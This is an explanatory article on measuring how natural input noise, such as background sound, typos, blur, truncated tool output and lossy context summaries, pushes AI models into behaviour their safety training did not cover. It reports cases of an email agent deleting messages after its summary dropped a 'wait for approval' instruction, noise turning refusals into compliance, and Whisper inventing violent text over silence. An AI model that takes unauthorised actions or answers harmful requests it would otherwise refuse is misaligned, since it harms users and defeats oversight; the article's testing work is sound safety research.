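# Ordinary input noise as a trigger for AI behaviour that safety training did not cover

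## What ordinary input noise is and how it can lead a model outside its training

Natural noise is degradation of an AI system's input that arises in ordinary use, without anyone intending to change the system's behaviour. For example, a caller speaks over traffic, a scanner smears a line of print, or a user hits the wrong key. The models behind chatbots, voice assistants and software agents receive such input all the time and usually handle it. Developers also give these models safety training, a later stage of training meant to make them refuse dangerous requests, acknowledge gaps in their knowledge and follow the user's instructions. Because this stage cannot cover every kind of damage, ordinary noise may lead a model to do something its safety training did not prepare it for. How often this happens has to be measured.

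The form of the noise depends on the channel through which input reaches the model. Audio may include a television in the next room, or several seconds of silence after the speaker has walked away from the phone. A photo of a receipt taken in a dim restaurant may be dark and unclear. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) lists fifteen such image corruptions with their usual causes, including grain from low light, motion blur from a fast-moving camera, and artefacts from JPEG compression. Typed text can contain swapped letters when somebody writes one-handed on a bus. An agent's tools, the programs it calls to search the web or read a file, return damaged input when a request times out and only half a page comes back.

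Conversation history is the least obvious channel. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session runs long, the surrounding software often replaces earlier exchanges with a shorter summary, a step called compaction. The model loses whatever the summary leaves out. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined 44 real sessions in which people working with a coding agent set 269 constraints before a compaction. The summaries lost 6.2% of the users' feature requirements but 36.8% of their statements about what the agent should not do or touch. Calling this noise stretches the word a little, but the effect is much like that of a bad phone line, because the model is missing something the user said.

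### Noise, test perturbations and attacks

For years, researchers have tested models by deliberately damaging their inputs, but much of that damage is not natural noise. In its review of earlier work, *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (2026) complains that many of the edits, such as paraphrases and irrelevant inserted sentences, are meant to probe models rather than reproduce what users do.

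Training a model on artificial errors can do little to help it handle real ones. *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* (Belinkov and Bisk, 2017) compared real misspellings, from sources such as Wikipedia edit histories, with artificial errors, such as replacing one letter in each word with a neighbouring key. Training a French-to-English model on these key errors raised its score on them from 4.3 to 29.8 on BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of overlap with a human translation, but its score on the real misspellings rose only from 12.6 to 13.2. The models were small and are now very old, so the numbers do not carry over to current models, but a test that relies on easily generated random errors can still fail to show how a model handles real ones.

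An attack differs from natural noise in how somebody arrived at the input, and not necessarily in the input itself. Yang, Ho and Lee (2025), in *Towards Holistic Evaluation of Large Audio-Language Models*, list added silence and background noise among the jailbreaking techniques (manipulations meant to get past safety training) that evaluators try on audio models. The same hum could come from a refrigerator. Hendrycks and Dietterich put the distinction in a form that is useful well beyond images. Let f be a classifier, x an image with correct label y, and c a corruption that occurs with its real-world frequency. Robustness to ordinary corruption is then an average over corruptions and images,

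E_c [ P( f(c(x)) = y ) ],

while robustness to attack is a minimum over all the small changes δ that an adversary could select,

min_δ P( f(x + δ) = y ).

For safety one replaces "correct label" with "acceptable behaviour", and the quantity of interest for natural noise is still the average.

An ordinary user gets one draw from the noise. An attacker can keep drawing until something works. If the model fails with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one failure in k tries is

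1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.1% and k = 1,000, this is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. An attacker who sends 1,000 requests will therefore more likely than not succeed, even though a user who sends one request to the same model runs a risk of only one in a thousand.

The smaller number should not reassure a developer too much, because a thousand users who send one request each also have a 63% chance of at least one failure between them. According to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), the chance of a given bad behaviour varies from query to query and is often below 1% without being zero, and much of the risk in deployment frequently comes from the queries where that chance is highest. An attacker searches for those queries, whereas ordinary users meet them only by chance, so success rates from attack experiments are poor estimates of p for natural noise.

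p also depends on chance in the model's own sampling. Language models usually pick each word partly at random, so a model can refuse an input on one run and comply with it on the next. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that a single answer per prompt from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, agreed with the majority verdict over twenty answers only 92.5% of the time. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports that testing each prompt once or a few times underestimates the risk. So if a model refuses a clean request once and complies with the noisy version once, the noise may not be the cause.

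### Which behaviour counts

Off-policy behaviour is behaviour that the developer's rules for the model don't allow or that its safety training didn't address. (In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, "off-policy" instead means learning about one strategy from data that another strategy produced.) *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) uses a narrower term, restricted behaviours, for those that safety training teaches a model to avoid. The broader term is useful because a model that puts a threat into the transcript of an empty recording may not break any written rule.

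Ordinary input noise can lead to three kinds of failure. A model may comply with a harmful request it would have refused without the noise. It may respond to a harmless input with invented or alarming output, as when a speech recogniser writes a sentence nobody spoke. Or it may lose or misread an instruction and take an action the user had not authorised, like the email agent in *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) that deleted messages after a summary left out the user's instruction to wait.

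These failures need separate counts because they can occur in different situations. Noise can remove a refusal only when the request is harmful, and such requests are presumably a small part of most traffic. Invented output can follow almost any input. Unauthorised actions require an agent with tools and a user who has set a limit. A pooled rate would mostly reflect the mix of traffic in the test.

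Noise also causes many failures that are only annoying, such as when the model answers a different question, asks the user to repeat, or refuses an acceptable request. These failures don't count as off-policy behaviour, but they aren't evidence of safety either. In *RedVox*, Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2026) tested eight speech-capable models on harmful and stereotyping requests, and used the label "safe by accident" for responses that were harmless only because the model misunderstood. GPT-realtime-2 had the lowest rate of unsafe answers, and 9.9% of its responses were safe by accident. Those responses don't show whether the model would have refused or complied if it had understood the request better.

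Noise can also push a model towards refusal. In *Can Typos Cause Harm?*, Zinjad, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2026) studied what they call "benign but imperfect user input" and found that typos and paraphrases changed the safety of answers in both directions, with some unsafe answers turning into refusals. Such changes can cancel out in the overall rate of unsafe answers. If typos turn 12 refusals into compliance and 12 compliant answers into refusals over 1,000 harmful requests, the rate stays the same, but the model now answers 12 requests it previously refused. Only a comparison of clean–noisy pairs (the same input with and without the degradation) reveals those 12, and it takes repeated runs to tell them apart from flips that would have happened anyway.

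### Why noise might take a model outside its training

A language model learns first from a very large and varied body of text, then from a much narrower set of safety examples, so it can read and answer many kinds of input that those examples didn't cover. On some of these inputs, its tendency to refuse does not carry over, and it answers requests it would otherwise refuse. Wei and colleagues called this failure mismatched generalization.

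Applied to noise, this suggests that moderate damage is the most dangerous. A lightly damaged request still resembles the safety training examples, and a badly damaged one is unintelligible. When the damage is moderate, a model may understand what the user wants but not recognise it as something to refuse. If so, a model that gets better at reading damaged input could become less safe on it, unless its safety training broadens at the same pace. Wei and colleagues made a similar point about larger models in general.

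This argument calls for some caution because its original evidence came from 2023 models and deliberately strange inputs. Typos and background chatter are common enough that safety training may well include some. Savoldi and colleagues tested more ordinary conditions by attaching a six-second clip of silence or background noise to harmful written requests. Most of the open models gave more unsafe or borderline answers than they had to the text alone, up to 20% more for Voxtral. The wording of the requests was identical, so the result fits the idea of a mismatch. But silence had an effect too, which suggests that the presence of any audio input mattered, and perhaps not the noise.

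A different problem arises when the input carries little information. A generative model has to produce something, and where the evidence is weak its output will lean on whatever was likely in its training data. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, studied a simpler version of this, in networks that classify inputs or predict a number. As inputs moved further from the training data, predictions on eight datasets tended towards a constant, close to the best guess available without seeing the input. Formally it is the value f that minimises the average training loss

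(1/N) Σ L(f, y_i),

where y_i is the correct answer to training example i and the input itself does not appear. For an ordinary classifier this guess is just the frequency of each label. If 70% of the training pictures showed cats, a hopelessly blurred photograph should get a probability of about 70% for "cat". Their explanation is that unfamiliar inputs produce weaker signals inside the network, so that the fixed terms the network adds at each layer come to dominate the output. Adversarial inputs were an exception to the pattern, which is one more reason not to infer the effects of ordinary noise from those of attacks.

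This behaviour is fairly cautious in a classifier, but it may not be in a system that writes text, because the most likely output is a fluent sentence. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, writes that when sound is weak or absent in Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, "the prior takes over", meaning the model's expectation of what text usually looks like. The size of the effect varies widely between models. With 30% of the audio masked, the fairly small Whisper model in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) inserted 38 times as much spurious material as Qwen3-1.7B. When audio models described two silent clips for *MECAT* (2025), one reported the words "Oh no, I'm sorry", while Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly reported no speech in either.

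The input does not have to vanish for expectation to win. Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, showed vision-language models pictures that contradict what one would expect, such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder instead of a parrot. They fitted the relation

logit P(image wins) = a log τ − b π + c,

where logit means the logarithm of the odds, τ is the clarity of the image and π is the strength of the model's expectation when it sees no image. Both weights, a and b, were clearly positive for ten of eleven open models, so blur moves the answer towards "parrot" whether the expectation is weak or strong. Clarity had an effect in the same direction on GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. The two terms together explained only 3 to 10% of the variation in the open models' answers, however, so the formula describes a tendency and is of little use for predicting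 a particular answer.

The fallback behaviour depends partly on the model. *From Loops to Oops* (2024) treats repetition, degenerate text and hallucination (fluent output that nothing in the input supports) as related responses to uncertainty, with larger models falling back on the more complex ones. This makes errors harder to catch when checking outputs, since a repeating loop is much easier to spot than a plausible but unsupported sentence.

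Training can change the fallback, though. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, fine-tuned a language model on trivia questions, some of them beyond its knowledge. When they labelled those questions with the true answers, the model guessed wrongly on unfamiliar test questions. When they labelled them "I don't know", it increasingly gave that reply instead. Assigning the same number of "I don't know" labels at random did not teach it to tell familiar questions from unfamiliar ones.

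Rewards had a similar effect. On four-option questions scored +2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one, a blind guess averages 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75. The models learned to guess when abstaining scored −3 and to abstain when it scored 0, which was the better choice in each case. These were clean questions about obscure facts, so applying the result to static and blur is conjecture, but it gives some hope that a developer could train a model to ask for a repeat.

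Something similar probably happens when an agent loses an instruction. If its summary no longer contains "wait for my approval", the agent sees an ordinary task and an ordinary message to continue, and its training makes it likely to continue.

To measure how often these failures happen, a developer collects inputs that resemble real use, adds the kinds of noise that real conditions produce, and runs the clean and noisy versions several times each. A human or model grader sorts the responses into harmless ones and the three kinds of failure, and the developer weights the resulting rates by how common each kind of noise is in real traffic. If a failure is too rare to appear in a sample of practical size, the developer must extrapolate its rate from probabilities that can be estimated from the sample.

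## Choosing and building the degraded inputs

A noise test should start from a list of what damages the system's real inputs, and how often. The developer's logs include much of this information, such as the resolution and compression of uploaded images, the error codes that tools return, and the number of times the software compacted a history. Audio takes a little more work, because someone has to estimate how loud the background was. Published counts can fill some of the gaps, but they are few and easy to misread.

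### How common noise is in real traffic

David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, write that over 40% of real user inputs to language models contain typing errors or "grammatical noise". They take the figure from *Resilience of Large Language Models for Noisy Instructions* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2024). Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 check 500 user inputs from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations that users had shared, for typing errors, grammar mistakes, and unrelated content next to the main question. More than 40% of the inputs had at least one of the three, so the share with typing or grammar errors could be a good deal lower.

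With 500 inputs, chance makes the figure uncertain by about four percentage points either way. The larger doubts are about how strictly GPT-4 judged grammar and whether people who share their conversations type like everyone else. The figure also counts a missing comma the same as an unreadable sentence. It is decent evidence that imperfect input is common, but unsuitable as a weight for estimating a failure rate.

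For sound, *VAANI Noise Event Dataset* (Kumar J, Basu and colleagues, 2026) reports the background noises that listeners marked in 72,756 short clips of spontaneous speech, recorded on mobile devices across India. Coughs, lip smacks and similar human sounds occurred in 37.8% of the clips, animals in 31.3%, traffic in 24.9%, and babies or children in 16.1%. Household appliances and other machines occurred in only 1.3%. About a quarter of the clips had two or more kinds of noise. The released set contains only clips with some noise, so these figures describe the mix of noises but not how often phone users' recordings contain noise.

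The mix of noise also depends on whether one counts clips or hours. Human sounds account for the most clips, but they last 0.42 seconds on average and fill only 4.5 of the roughly 63 hours of marked noise, while animal sounds fill 22.4. The number of clips is the better guide if the concern is that a cough hides the word "not", while hours are more useful if the concern is that long stretches of noise degrade recognition.

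For software agents, *Learning to Act under Noise* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) offers a checklist of noise types. Tools can return errors or results that are truncated, misleading or full of needless detail, and users can be vague, inconsistent or long-winded. How often each of these happens depends on the tools, so the rates have to come from logs.

A rare kind of noise is worth testing if the failure it might cause is serious. For example, a truncated file that leads an agent to delete the wrong folder could matter more than a thousand mistyped recipe questions.

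### ImageNet-C and its metric

The next step is to damage the inputs by known amounts. The historical model for this is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich built from the validation photographs of ImageNet, a standard collection for testing object recognition. They used fifteen corruptions in four groups: noise, blur, weather, and digital damage such as compression. They applied each corruption at five severities, which gives 75 damaged copies of the test set. Where possible, they also varied the damage within a severity, so that each foggy image has different fog. They asked researchers not to train on these corruptions, because the purpose was to test how a model handles damage that was not in its training data.

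For a corruption c, the corruption error is

CE_c = (E_1,c + … + E_5,c) / (B_1,c + … + B_5,c),

where E_s,c is the model's error rate at severity s and B_s,c is the error rate of a baseline model, the older network AlexNet. The division stops hard corruptions from dominating the total. The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the fifteen values, written as a percentage.

Suppose a model gets 30, 35, 40, 50 and 65% of foggy images wrong as the fog thickens, and the baseline gets 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90% wrong. The sums are 220 and 350, so the corruption error is 220 / 350, or 63%. Part of that advantage may come from the model being better at recognising objects even without fog. The relative corruption error therefore subtracts the clean error rate from every term. With clean error rates of 24% for the model and 44% for the baseline, it is (220 − 120) / (350 − 220), or 77%. Without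 this correction, ResNet-50, a newer network, had an mCE of 76.7 against AlexNet's 100 in the original results, but with it Hendrycks and Dietterich found negligible change in relative robustness between the two families.

The noise types and severities carry over easily to a safety test, but the metric does not, because it divides by the baseline model's failure rate. Off-policy behaviour may be so rare that the baseline model fails only twice in a thousand inputs, and one more failure by chance would then cut the ratio by a third. Subtracting the failure rate on clean inputs from the rate on noisy inputs is safer.

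Weighting all severities equally is also wrong for estimating the failure rate in ordinary use. If a model fails on 0.1% of lightly damaged inputs, 0.5% of moderately damaged ones and 2% of badly damaged ones, the plain average is 0.87%. If 90% of real traffic is lightly damaged, 9% moderately and 1% badly, the actual rate is about 0.16%.

Saving damaged inputs can also damage them further. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, found that the downloadable ImageNet-C files were harder to classify than the same corruptions applied in memory, because saving the files had added JPEG compression. Under the heaviest Gaussian noise (random changes to every pixel), a network trained on noisy images classified 57% of images correctly in memory and 10% from the saved files, although a person can hardly see the difference. Averaged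 over severities, training on noise seemed to improve accuracy under this noise by 27 percentage points in memory, but by less than 4 on the files. Anyone who saves damaged inputs in a lossy format, or sends them over a phone line, should put the clean versions through the same step.

### What later image benchmarks changed

Models now train on huge collections of web images, which already contain blur and compression. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) easily found pictures in one such collection, LAION, that resemble the corrupted images in the ImageNet-C benchmark, and argued in *LAION-C* that the benchmark no longer tests unfamiliar input. They designed six artificial distortions to replace it, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures. On these, accuracy fell and differences between models became much larger.

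These distortions are unsuitable for testing natural noise, since ordinary cameras don't turn photographs into mosaics. The observation behind them is still useful, because blurred photographs may be an example of the mismatched generalization that Wei and colleagues described, being common in early training but rare in safety training.

*VLM-RobustBench* (2026) applies the ImageNet-C method to vision-language models, which answer questions about images. It has 42 corruptions at three severities and seven more that are either on or off, for a total of 133 settings. It also tests every model with the image removed. This control is easy to run and valuable, because image noise can hardly matter for a question the model would answer the same way without the image. In a safety test, the same control would show whether the model got the harmful part of a request from the image.

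The other change is that *VLM-RobustBench* reports more than an average, which can hide a few bad failures. It also gives the largest drop in accuracy over all settings and the share of settings in which accuracy falls by more than a tenth of its value on clean inputs. It gives the largest drop at low severity too, which is probably the most relevant of these figures for ordinary use.

When failures are rare, however, the worst results may be due to chance. If the true failure rate is 1% in all 133 settings and the tester runs 200 inputs in each, about two settings will show six or more failures, at least three times the true rate, by luck alone. A setting that looks bad needs a second run on fresh inputs before the tester concludes that this kind of noise is dangerous.

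In *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models under 19 corruptions at five severities. Mild corruption sometimes raised accuracy, partly because models happened to switch from wrong answers to right ones, while the probabilities they assigned to answers became less reliable. Sui and colleagues therefore score the questions a model initially got right separately from those it initially got wrong, and check whether a change persists as the corruption gets worse. They also chose test images on which predictions respond to corruption, which makes the test sensitive but means its failure rates can't be used as estimates for general use.

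### Adding noise to speech

Testers usually give the strength of background sound as a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the power of the wanted sound divided by the power of the noise. In decibels it is

SNR = 10 log₁₀(P_speech / P_noise).

At 0 dB the two are equally powerful. At 10 dB the speech has ten times the power of the noise, at 20 dB a hundred times, and at −5 dB the noise has about three times the power of the speech. To mix a recording at a chosen ratio, one multiplies the noise waveform by

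g = √( P_speech / (P_noise × 10^(SNR/10)) ).

If the speech has power 0.04 and the noise 0.01, a ratio of 10 dB requires noise of power 0.004, so g is √0.4, or about 0.63.

The ratio is an average over a clip, which can be misleading when the noise is short. In the VAANI recordings, the average clip lasts 6.05 seconds and the average cough or lip smack 0.42. If a tester mixes in such a sound at a ratio of 10 dB over the whole clip, the noise power during those 0.42 seconds is 14 times its clip average, or 11.6 dB higher. The cough is then slightly louder than the speech and may drown out a word. If nobody is speaking, the ratio has no meaning, so the tester has to specify the loudness of the noise itself.

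The noise often comes from a published collection. *MUSAN* (Snyder, Chen and Povey, 2015) contains about 109 hours of audio, made up of 60 hours of speech, 42.5 of music and 6 of assorted noises, all under licences that allow commercial use. The 929 noise files range from dial tones and fax machines to rain, footsteps and idling cars. Snyder and colleagues kept intelligible speech out of these files, so a tester who wants background voices has to take them from the speech part. That part consists of audiobooks and government hearings, which don't sound much like relatives talking at home.

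*Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2024) adds sounds from MUSAN and three other collections to clean speech at signal-to-noise ratios of 10, 20, 30 and 40 dB. Its 114 perturbations also include echo, speed changes, special effects and deliberate attacks, and a test of natural noise should leave out the attacks. Even at 10 dB, the harshest background-noise setting, the speech is ten times as powerful as the noise, so a developer whose users call from bars will need lower ratios.

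Shah and colleagues score a speech recogniser by its word error rate, which is the number of words that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to correct the transcript, divided by the number of words spoken. They divide the increase in this rate over clean speech by an estimate of how much the damage lowers perceived sound quality, which comes from models that predict human ratings. This estimate replaces the AlexNet baseline, so the score no longer depends on the quirks of one old system. Whisper large-v2 ranked first on this score, though it was tenth on a public leaderboard based on ordinary speech datasets. The leaderboard's top model, Canary-1B, ranked fifth.

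The benchmark also includes real recordings of dinner parties and meetings. Whisper large-v2 had a normalised degradation of 3.1 with added environmental noise and 40.9 on speech from distant microphones in these recordings. Noise can't explain the whole gap, because the score was still 34.9 with close microphones. This is probably because people at dinner interrupt each other and leave sentences unfinished, whereas the clean comparison used audiobook readers. Still, a developer who had tested only the added noise would have had little warning of how the model performs on real conversations.

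### Damaging text and tool output

Text needs a different measure of severity. Wang and colleagues used word error rate for this too, in four bands up to roughly 40%. For speech recognition errors, they ran a small Whisper model on more than 1,000 hours of recordings and trained a language model to imitate its mistakes. For scanning errors, they swapped characters that look alike, and for grammar mistakes, they trained on grammar-correction data in reverse. Their typing errors were an equal mix of common misspellings, neighbouring keys and random characters. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) improves on this typing method by generating typos from each language's keyboard layout, so German typos differ from Russian ones.

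Different kinds of error can do different amounts of damage at the same word error rate. Wang and colleagues found that scanning errors lowered accuracy on exam questions more than speech recognition errors at a similar rate, while grammar mistakes did the least harm. They suggest that a model splits a word with a wrong character into unfamiliar pieces, whereas a speech recogniser usually writes real words, even if they are the wrong ones. The three models tested date from 2023 and early 2024, and the size of the effect may differ in current ones. A tester should still set severities separately for each kind of error.

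Tool output is easier to damage realistically because the common faults are simple, such as a page cut off halfway, a timeout message, or an answer buried in irrelevant text. Chen and colleagues had a language model write such faults into tool results at random points in a task. Real error messages from logs are better where they exist, since invented ones may be more polite and informative than what a broken server returns.

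### Whether synthetic damage predicts natural failures

Nearly all of this damage is artificial, and artificial damage may be a poor guide to the real world. The main evidence comes from *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020), which tested 204 image classifiers in 213 conditions. Some conditions used synthetic corruptions, and others used unmodified images that differed from the original test set, such as ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs collected by repeating the original procedure.

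They first had to separate robustness from accuracy. Take one model that falls from 80% to 75% on the new images and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second is still ahead, but it has lost much more. Taori and colleagues define effective robustness as

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where acc₁ and acc₂ are a model's accuracies on the original and new images, and β(x) is the accuracy on the new images that one would expect from an ordinary model with original accuracy x. They fitted β to 78 models that had no special robustness training.

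Effective robustness to synthetic corruption correlated only weakly with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (r = 0.24), so one explains roughly 6% of the variation in the other. Most training methods that helped against synthetic corruption did little for natural changes. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, but the gains were small and inconsistent.

This is a serious warning against inferring from a benchmark average that a model is robust in the real world. It is weaker evidence about noise, because the photographs in ImageNetV2 are different pictures, not especially blurred or grainy ones. A low correlation with them doesn't show that synthetic blur is a bad substitute for real blur. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, cite earlier work in which robustness to synthetic blur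 strongly predicted robustness to real blur. But the misspellings that Belinkov and Bisk tested show that synthetic and real versions of the same kind of noise can differ a great deal.

Taori and colleagues also allow that particular corruptions may predict better than the average of many, and Laugros and colleagues followed this up. They measured how far training on one of 40 corruptions improves robustness to another, and used the results to sort the corruptions into six groups. Models' robustness to two corruptions from the same group correlated at 0.67 on average, against 0.10 for corruptions from different groups. They then generated benchmarks with three corruptions from each group. The mean correlation with five natural test sets was 0.748, against 0.702 for ImageNet-C. For ImageNetV2 alone, ImageNet-C did better, with 0.857 against 0.785.

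Those correlations are not directly comparable with the much lower 0.24, because Laugros and colleagues correlated plain drops in accuracy over 21 models without subtracting what a model's clean accuracy would predict. Their improvement over ImageNet-C is also modest. The advice still takes little effort to follow. Testing with five sorts of static is nearly the same as repeating one test five times, and a set with one sort each of static, echo, dropouts, distant speech and background voices will probably reveal more.

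A developer also needs some inputs that were already damaged when they arrived. Shah and colleagues point out that natural recordings may reflect average performance well, but that their noise is uncontrolled, so developers can't tell which kind causes the failures. Synthetic damage lets developers test each kind separately, but they still need real inputs to check whether the synthetic mix is realistic. If real noisy calls produce failures at three times the rate predicted from the synthetic mix, the mix is missing something. Replayed conversations are useful for this comparison because they keep whatever damage was in the original users' inputs.

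### From errors in noise to nearby errors

Random noise and deliberate attacks need different tests, but for a simple classifier there is an exact relation between them. Take a clean image with n pixel values and add to each an independent Gaussian error with standard deviation σ. Suppose that the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat and lies at distance d. Only movement towards the boundary can cause an error, and in that one direction the noise again has standard deviation σ. The error rate is therefore μ = Φ(−d/σ), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. Solving for the distance gives the formula in Ford and colleagues,

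d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ).

With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so the boundary is about 0.23 away. The typical length of the noise is σ√n, which is about 39 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels (150,528 values). The nearest error is therefore about 170 times closer than a typical noisy image. Almost all of the noise is in directions that don't bring the image closer to the boundary, while an attacker can move straight towards it. Lowering the error rate to one in a million would move the boundary out only to 0.48.

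Real networks have curved boundaries, but for most images in the networks that Ford and colleagues tested, the nearest error they could find was about as far away as the formula predicts. A digit classifier trained to resist attacks was an exception. For image classifiers, even a small error rate in random noise suggests that an attacker will find an error close to the original image.

The arithmetic does not apply to language models. Typed text has no σ, because changing a letter replaces one set of tokens with another, and there is no agreed distance between them. In a recording, noise from a television in the next room does not act like independent errors in each sample. When a model's output is partly random, the chance of failure varies from input to input, so there is also no sharp boundary between inputs that cause failure and inputs that don't.

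Even for sound, where distances do exist, a model that handles ordinary noise better than another can handle attacks worse. In *Speech Robust Bench*, Whisper large-v2 did much better under ordinary damage than the large version of an older recogniser, Wav2Vec 2.0, with average scores of 13.0 and 42.4 (lower is better). Under attacks computed for each recording, Whisper's word error rate rose by 53.6 points and Wav2Vec 2.0's by 31.1. A good result on natural noise is therefore not evidence that a model is safe against attack.

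### Clean–noisy pairs and the check on meaning

The test compares clean–noisy pairs, in which everything except the damage should be identical, including the model version, instructions, sampling settings and file format. It helps to record the noise file, where it starts, how loud it is and which random seed produced it, so that others can rebuild a pair that led to a failure. For agents, Chen and colleagues add the useful condition that the task must remain solvable. They measure robustness as the success rate on clean runs minus the success rate on noisy runs of the same task.

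David and colleagues found a real case where changes in opposite directions nearly cancelled out. They gave three small open models 100 prompts, half of them malicious, once clean and once with each of two kinds of typing damage. Of the 294 malicious clean-damaged pairs they could judge, 15 changed from refusal to compliance and 12 from compliance to refusal. The net change was only one percentage point, but 9% of the pairs changed. Each model always took its most likely next word, so random sampling didn't affect the comparison, but the results don't show how often a failure would occur under normal sampling. The 9% is also not a rate for ordinary users, because one kind of damage put a typo in every second word, and David and colleagues do not claim that the other matches any measured population.

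Inputs that were already degraded when collected have no clean version to compare them with. Someone can read the transcript of a noisy call aloud in a quiet room, but the new recording will lack the original hesitations and raised voice. Meetings recorded with close and distant microphones at the same time provide a closer match, because the words and the speaker are the same.

The last step is to check whether a person can still recover the meaning. Li and colleagues did this for images. They gave 19 people 2.5 seconds to look at each distorted picture and then asked them to choose among 16 categories, for 11,400 trials in all. For requests to an assistant, one person could hear or read only the noisy version and write down what the user wanted, and a second person could compare that answer with the clean original.

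Inputs that fail the check should stay in the test as a separate group. They are useful for testing whether a model invents something when the input gives it little information, but they can't show whether it ignores a readable instruction.

A model's judgement cannot fully replace this check. David and colleagues report that intent survived in 94.6% of their pairs, but they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge whether the answering model had understood the damaged prompt, not whether a person could read it. A person may be able to read a prompt that the model misunderstands. A model may also understand a harmful request that no person can make out, since the best models in Li and colleagues' experiment matched or beat the best human observers. When a model gives a detailed answer to an input from the unreadable group, the grader should compare the answer with the clean original before calling it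 an invention.

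## Speech recognisers that write words nobody said

Invented output is easiest to measure in speech recognition, because any words in the transcript of a recording without speech are wrong. Most of the evidence concerns Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022. Several newer recognisers are more accurate, but Zolkepli reports that people still download Whisper's large-v3 version about 4.6 million times a month, roughly eight times as often as its nearest open rival.

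### Why Whisper writes over silence

Whisper has two parts. An encoder turns a 30-second window of audio, padded if the recording is shorter, into a series of vectors. A decoder then writes the transcript one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The probability of a transcript y for audio x is

P(y | x) = ∏ P(y_t | y_1, …, y_{t−1}, x),

so each token depends on both the audio and the text written so far. The decoder is in effect a language model that also receives sound, and when the sound is uninformative it falls back on likely text. To leave a recording blank, it must give its end-of-text token the highest probability before it has written anything. Once it has written a first word, the easiest continuation is often the rest of a sentence.

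As a safeguard, OpenAI's code can discard the transcript when the probability the decoder assigns to a special no-speech token exceeds a threshold, 0.6 by default. Its weakness is that this probability comes from the same decoder that tends to produce text from silence.

Other designs have an easier way to output nothing. *Calm-Whisper* (Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues, 2025) compared Whisper large-v3 with Conformer-CTC on UrbanSound8K, a collection of 8,732 short clips of city noise such as air conditioners and street music. Whisper wrote something for 99.97% of the clips and Conformer-CTC for 13.52%. A CTC model gives each short slice of audio a label, which can be blank, and it writes nothing if every slice is blank. The two models were also trained on different data, so the design may not explain the whole gap.

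When audio contains no speech, Whisper often writes a line from the end of a video. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) collected 121,378 invented transcripts. "Thank you" made up 25% of them and "thanks for watching" another 10%, and some were credits such as "subtitles by the amara org community". The researchers attribute this to training on video transcripts. Subtitles often show a credit or a farewell over closing music, so the model presumably learned to write these lines for audio without speech.

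Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Careless Whisper*, suspect a link to YouTube in particular. They cite reporting that OpenAI used Whisper to transcribe over a million hours of YouTube videos as training data for GPT-4. That reporting doesn't cover what OpenAI trained Whisper itself on, so the phrases themselves are better evidence of the link.

### How often it happens when people are speaking

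The best-known estimate is that about 1% of Whisper's transcripts contain invented text. Koenecke and colleagues obtained it in April and May 2023 by running 13,140 interview recordings, averaging about ten seconds, through OpenAI's online service twice. The speakers were 437 people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. Because invented text tends to change from run to run while real words stay the same, they looked for recordings whose two transcripts differed by several tokens and were longer than what the speaker had said, then checked these by hand. When one speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter", the first run added a line about softened butter and the second a line about egg wash.

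Invented text appeared in at least one of the two runs for 187 recordings, or 1.4%. These recordings produced 312 faulty transcripts, or 1.2% of all 26,280. So 125 recordings failed both times, and a recording that failed in one run had about an 80% chance of failing in the other. Because the risk is concentrated in certain recordings, a tester estimating the overall rate learns more from new recordings than from many more runs on the same ones.

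Koenecke and colleagues classed 38% of the faulty transcripts as harmful, or about one in 220 of all transcripts. In one of these, the recogniser followed a remark about a boy taking an umbrella with the claim that he "killed a number of people". They also counted "Thank you for watching" as harmful, because it falsely presents the speaker as a broadcaster. Violence, sexual content and stereotypes alone account for 19% of the faulty transcripts, or about one in 440 of all transcripts.

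The 1.4% is probably an undercount, because the method misses invented text that was identical in both runs. It may miss many stock phrases, which are the most likely to repeat. The service later improved. When Koenecke and colleagues tried the 187 recordings again in December 2023, only 12 still produced invented text.

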